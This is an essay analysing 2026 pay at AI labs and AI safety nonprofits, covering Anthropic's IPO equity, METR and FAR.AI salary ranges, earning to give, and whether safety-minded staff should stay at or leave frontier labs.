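AI companies have competed fiercely for staff since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Earlier pay is hard to trace, partly because California did not require employers with 15 or more staff to put salary ranges in job adverts until January 2023. Early that year, Anthropic advertised for a "prompt engineer and librarian" at $175,000 to $335,000. In December 2025, OpenAI offered $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks from its models. By August 2026, Anthropic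 was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, as Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*.

The jobs are too different to calculate how fast lab pay grew, but shares clearly account for most of the increase. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in its February 2026 funding round, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Its initial public offering (IPO) in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Fore's (2026) *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. The table shows roughly what $100,000 of shares granted at each valuation would have been worth at the IPO.

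| Date of grant | Anthropic's valuation | Value of the grant at the IPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $2,440,000 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $820,000 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $395,000 |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $100,000 |

The real gains were somewhat smaller because Anthropic issued new shares to investors, which diluted existing shares. Still, someone who joined in March 2025 did about six times as well from the same grant as someone who joined eleven months later.

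### Why a few researchers earn so much

The largest offers go to a small number of researchers. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered OpenAI researchers packages of $100 million. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of $50,000 a year for a postdoc, $1 million for most researchers at frontier labs, and more than $30 million for the best known.

Epoch AI thinks even a small advantage over other researchers could explain the top researchers' pay, because of what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. It occurs when one person's work can reach a huge market and several less able people can't replace them.

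AI research meets both conditions. A lab's customers all use the same few models, so one good idea can improve the product for all of them. Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). A researcher whose ideas raised that by 0.1% would have brought in about $33 million.

Hiring more researchers doesn't easily make up for hiring less skilled ones, because labs have limited computing power for experiments. Suppose a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. The best researcher would learn something useful from three of them, and a very good one from two. A second very good researcher would probably learn from the same two, so the lab would still miss the third.

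Labs also pay more because they see themselves as competing for an enormous prize, so even a slightly better chance of winning is worth a lot to them. Top researchers can command higher pay because they know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and because many manage teams. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has a good way to measure researcher quality, so it can't say how much of the pay gap the superstar effect explains.

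If the account is broadly right, what this market pays a researcher is a poor guide to what she would add at a safety nonprofit, because the nonprofit doesn't sell a product to a billion people. The account also implies that the famous offers are nearly irrelevant to someone changing careers at 45. The pay of ordinary lab staff matters much more to that person, and Anthropic's IPO filings provide some of the best evidence on it.

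### Two averages that no new hire receives

Anthropic spent about $1.7 billion on its 5,300 employees in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.3 million per person at an annual rate. Share awards made up $1.1 billion of the total. The remaining $600 million, which would include payroll taxes and benefits as well as salaries, comes to about $450,000 per person a year.

The share figure, about $830,000 per person a year, is an accounting cost. Under American rules, a company generally values an award on the day it grants it and spreads that value over the vesting period. Shares granted to an engineer in 2024 are recorded at their 2024 price, whatever they are worth now. The average also combines cheap old awards with expensive new ones and covers both executives and recruiters, so it doesn't show what Anthropic offers a new safety researcher.

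At the IPO price of $83 a share, Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion in shares and options, an average of roughly $44 million each. The $44 million is the value of everything they had accumulated, while the $1.3 million is a cost for one year.

Most of that wealth comes from having joined early. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options, each the right to buy one share at a fixed price, which averaged $2.91. At a share price of $83, the average option was worth about $80. Options to buy $100,000 of shares at $2.91 each would have been worth about $2.75 million.

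The wealth is also very unevenly spread. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million each, and 600 early employees more than $100 million. If so, about half the staff had less than $10 million, under a quarter of the average. Those roughly 2,500 people would have held at most $25 billion in total, so the others would have averaged about $74 million or more.

At $83 a share, a new hire with the $2.4 million grant from the earlier example would receive about 28,900 shares, vesting over four years. For those shares to be worth $44 million, the price would have to rise about eighteenfold, which would value Anthropic at about $27 trillion. Apple, the world's most valuable company at the time of the IPO, was worth $5.12 trillion.

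Anthropic's shares could also fall. They opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $81.91 five days later, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). If the $2.4 million grant had been priced at the opening trade, its value would have fallen by about $640,000 by then. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that analysts with a buy rating set an average target of about $116. But revenue growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

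Even people who became rich on paper couldn't spend most of the money at once. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and they can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Someone with $10 million in vested shares could therefore have sold $1 million worth on the first day, but has to wait for the earnings report to sell another $3.5 million, and longer to sell the remaining $5.5 million. New employees can't sell any shares for their first six months because none vest before then.

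### One engineer and three employers

Suppose the staff engineer who earns $505,000 at Google gets offers from METR and a frontier lab, both for safety work. METR offers $394,500, the midpoint of its current range for technical staff. The lab offers $362,500, the midpoint of Anthropic's range for staff software engineers, plus the hypothetical $2.4 million grant. The table leaves out bonuses and pensions at the new employers, and includes FAR.AI's midpoint for a senior research engineer for comparison.

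| Choice | Yearly pay | Change from Google |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stay at Google | $505,000 | None |
| FAR.AI | $200,000 | 60% cut |
| METR | $394,500 | 22% cut |
| Lab, if its shares hold their value | $962,500 | 91% raise |
| Lab, if its shares lose half their value | $662,500 | 31% raise |
| Lab, if its shares become worthless | $362,500 | 28% cut |

Before 2022, someone in her position would usually have expected to take a pay cut for a safety job. In this example, the lab gives her a raise as long as its shares keep at least about a quarter of their value, and it pays more than METR unless the shares lose about 95%.

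METR pays more in cash, though. She would earn $32,900 a month before tax there, compared with $30,200 at the lab until her first shares vest and she can sell them. A family that needs $380,000 a year before tax could live on METR's salary, but at the lab it would have to sell shares to make up the difference. These figures support METR's claim that its base salaries compete with those of top labs.

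The lab offer also increases the pay she gives up by joining METR, from $110,500 a year compared with her Google pay to $568,000 compared with the offer. Her household minimum hasn't changed, so the METR job is no less affordable than before, but it may be much harder to accept.

Frontier-lab pay also strengthens the case for earning to give. If she joined the lab and donated the $568,000, she could pay for nearly three senior engineers at the midpoint of FAR.AI's range, and her job would still be in AI safety. But the shares vest slowly and she can deduct only a limited amount of her donations, so the amount would be lower and less certain. Some nonprofits would also refuse the money because of where she works.

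An engineer considering a job at a frontier lab has to check what the work involves. Labs hire engineers to make their models more capable and to sell them, as well as to make them safer, and the same salary range may cover all three. An engineer who joins a lab to build its billing system gets the raise without doing any AI safety work.

### How METR's salaries changed

METR competes with labs for many of the same people, and its advertised pay has risen since 2024. That year, it offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000 and research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. By March 2026, it offered $250,000 to $450,000 for a merged research role. In August, it advertised $286,000 to $503,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, who would run tests on new models and explain the results.

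| Advert | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research scientist, 2024 | $158,000–$365,000 | $261,500 |
| Research engineer, 2024 | $180,000–$420,000 | $300,000 |
| Research staff, March 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 | $350,000 |
| Evaluation staff, August 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 | $394,500 |

The midpoint of METR's pay range for engineers rose by 32% between 2024 and August 2026. The bottom of the range rose by 59% and the top by 20%. The comparison isn't exact, because METR now uses one title for engineers, scientists and team leads.

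The top figure is the least reliable sign of a raise, because METR had already advertised another technical role at $209,000 to $555,000 in 2024. The bottom figure is better evidence, since even the highest of the three 2024 minimums is $77,000 below the one from August 2026.

Competition from labs is a likely cause of the higher nonprofit salaries, since METR compares its own base salaries with theirs. Larger donations probably helped too, and the job adverts don't show how much each contributed. Some nonprofits did not follow, including FAR.AI, with its salary range of $150,000 to $250,000.

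METR still finds it hard to hire. Its founder, Barnes, told Business Insider that the group could raise the money it needed and that the supply of talent was the real limit, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR had 35 staff at the time and wanted to be many times larger. This doesn't quite fit her other comment, that fundraising constrains recruiting to some degree because of what AI companies offer. Perhaps METR can fund more jobs at its present salaries but not at a lab's total compensation. It is then unclear how much of the shortage would remain if METR could also match the labs' equity.

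### Who gets a lab offer

The engineer in the example is well placed. Anthropic had more than 500 open jobs in August 2026, with over 60 in AI research and engineering and 47 in security, while about 90 were in sales. Security is probably the best route for many experienced technology workers because their skills transfer directly. Competition is intense enough that some candidates pay more than $4,000 for private interview coaching.

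Anthropic also doesn't negotiate its offers, according to *Scoop*, an August article about its interviews (Mills, 2026). The policy protects people who negotiate badly, but a parent whose offer is $20,000 short of the household minimum can only accept or decline. GovAI or AIM might help a parent with the same shortfall.

There is much less evidence on pay for policy, operations and communications staff. Anthropic's $1.3 million average covers all employees, with no breakdown by profession. The estimates Cameron cites suggest that nearly every worker was a millionaire on paper after the IPO, which would have to include many non-technical staff. But they received their shares at lower valuations, so this doesn't show what a lawyer or press officer would get now. The average also doesn't show whether a policy job at a lab would pay more or less than the $595,000 that the senior associate earns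 at Milbank.

METR already paid senior operations staff well in 2024. It advertised its *Head of People* role at $275,000 to $315,000, or roughly $180,000 to $240,000 for a less senior candidate. It advertised its *Technical Recruiter* role at $150,000 to $200,000 when it had about 20 staff. The head of people midpoint, $295,000, was 5% below the $310,000 midpoint for METR's director of operations in 2026. The jobs differ, but the small gap suggests that METR's raises since 2024 went mainly to technical staff.

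There also seems to be no public count of safety staff who have left nonprofits, governments or universities for labs, though some individual moves are well known. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was leaving after nearly seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, also works at Anthropic. Barnes went the other way, leaving OpenAI in 2022 and founding METR.

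Labs recruit from the same community as the nonprofits. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, according to Transformer. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined. These registrations don't show how many people moved from nonprofits to labs, or whether they moved for money. A useful count would include everyone who worked at a set of nonprofits in, say, 2022, with where they work now, even if they stayed.

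### When a safety job makes people rich

The argument about pay and commitment, once made about nonprofits offering $150,000, now applies far more strongly to the labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a source cited by Mills.

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview. One applicant recalled the interviewer asking how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Another candidate admitted they wouldn't be happy with worthless stock, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Others remembered a more general question about giving up revenue for safety. A former employee said Anthropic suggests questions to interviewers without fully scripting them, which may explain the difference.

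Candidates can easily fake the reply, especially with a coach, as they can other interview answers about commitment. An honest person with three children might also give a worse answer than someone who has practised but cares less about safety.

Motives can also change after someone joins. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith said he would arrange his spending so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but he recognised that some risk of distorted judgment would remain. One reader asked why he took shares at all, since his work could involve finding that a model was unsafe to release. He replied that refusing them would help a good deal, but that an employee with no shares can still worry about losing a salary. Another Anthropic employee said that holding shares didn't affect their decisions much, and that being able to direct the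 money to good causes was worth the risk.

Carlsmith's plan is sensible for any household that moves to a lab. If the engineer's family bought a larger house and its household minimum rose to $500,000, METR's $394,500 would no longer cover it, so she couldn't leave the lab for METR even if she came to think the lab was dangerous. If the family instead keeps its old minimum and saves the difference, each year at the lab makes it easier to leave.

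Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. He had been there four months and left two months before any of the shares would have vested, he said in another article headed *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation.

Coxon didn't say how much he gave up. If he had held the $2.4 million grant from the example and it vested evenly, the shares from his first six months would have been worth $300,000 at the original price. He would have reached six months in November, around the time of the IPO.

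Giving up shares makes a warning more credible, because someone who was exaggerating would have had a financial reason to wait. But Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have helped him afford to resign. An equally worried colleague with a large mortgage and no other shares might have stayed until November, so staying wouldn't have shown that the colleague was less worried.

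### Working inside a lab or leaving it

Some people who could afford to leave stay because they think they can reduce more risk from inside. Carlsmith thought that helping to specify how Claude should behave might be the most useful thing he could do, even though he supports restraint in developing more capable AI. A researcher at a nonprofit can publish advice on a model's character, but the lab's staff write the specification and train the model on it. Karnofsky defends the related approach of helping companies adopt safety measures that don't slow them down, since companies are more likely to accept those.

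In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Two other accounts give this advice some support. Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. If he is right, an employee who is worried about this kind of AI development speeds it up by making the company more successful.

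The disagreement is partly about what a lab would do without these employees. If it would replace an engineer with someone nearly as good, her staying or leaving makes little difference. But if she is one of the few people who can persuade managers to delay a dangerous release, leaving could do real harm. She also has to consider whether her work mainly makes the model safer or easier to sell, because much of it may do both.

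Access to a lab's inner workings is a weaker reason to join one than it used to be. METR now places investigators inside labs for weeks at a time, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators. These jobs give an engineer some of an insider's knowledge without tying her wealth to the lab's share price. But investigators can't order a lab to change its plans, and there are very few of these jobs.

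High pay makes it hard to tell why people stay at frontier labs. More than 1,300 employees of these labs signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI might be advancing too fast for people to control, according to 金融界. They gave up far less by signing than they would have by resigning. Some surely stayed because they thought it was the best way to help, and others because they had $600,000 in shares vesting the next year. Many probably couldn't say which reason mattered more. Employees can better afford to leave once they have sold enough shares to cover their family's commitments, so share sales after the IPO may allow some of them to take Bengio's advice.

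### How lab fortunes could raise nonprofit salaries

The same shares that draw people away from nonprofits may eventually fund higher nonprofit salaries. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which could total more than $100 billion. The company has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the Anthropic and OpenAI IPOs to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

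Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies go public, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Most of it would presumably go to other causes, but if 5% went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than Manifund's thirteen funders together expect to give in 2026. Raising the pay of 2,000 people in the field by $100,000 each would cost $200 million a year, a tenth of that $2 billion.

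The money may take years to arrive, though. Berger's figure is a projection, and so far only Anthropic has completed its IPO. Employees can't yet sell most of their shares. Pledges such as Giving What We Can's aren't legally binding, and newly rich people often give little at first because they are busy. David Callahan, editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that he still expects Anthropic's staff to follow through eventually. A nonprofit that raises salaries now could run out of money before the donations come.

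Effective altruists went through a similar collapse in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed after a massive fraud and charities that had relied on grants from its foundation lost the money. Anthropic has real customers and revenue, and Kaufman told Transformer that charities wouldn't have to return donations of honestly earned shares even if the industry crashed. They could still lose the donations they expected in later years.

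Chen, who wrote *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), asked people who know the field how likely frontier labs were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One of them relayed Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen also suspects that existing funders such as Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI. One reply was that safety funding might matter less after a crash, because AI progress would slow. A researcher with a mortgage would still need an income, though. A fall in lab share prices could cut her employer's grants just as former lab staff started applying for the same nonprofit jobs, so a nonprofit salary offers less protection from a crash than it seems to.

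Independence is also a problem, because some of these nonprofits judge the companies whose shares would fund them. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic employees could become major donors to groups that might do these reviews. Critics quoted by Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, expect such donors to avoid groups that threaten the industry, such as PauseAI. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that donors wouldn't need to agree on everything to have this effect, because their separate gifts could still favour the same kinds of work if they share friends, advisers and an interest in Anthropic's success. The essay acknowledges that Anthropic's staff hold diverse views and that some may fund the company's critics.

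Nonprofits differ on accepting money from labs and their staff. METR takes none from either. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI had no published policy on donations from lab employees when Transformer checked in early 2026.

A nonprofit that turns down lab wealth has to find other donors to fund raises, while one that accepts it may be able to outbid the first for the same engineer. Good pay could then draw staff towards the nonprofits with the closest financial ties to the labs. A candidate who wants to do independent work may want to ask who funds the salary and how long the employer could keep paying it if lab shares fell by half.
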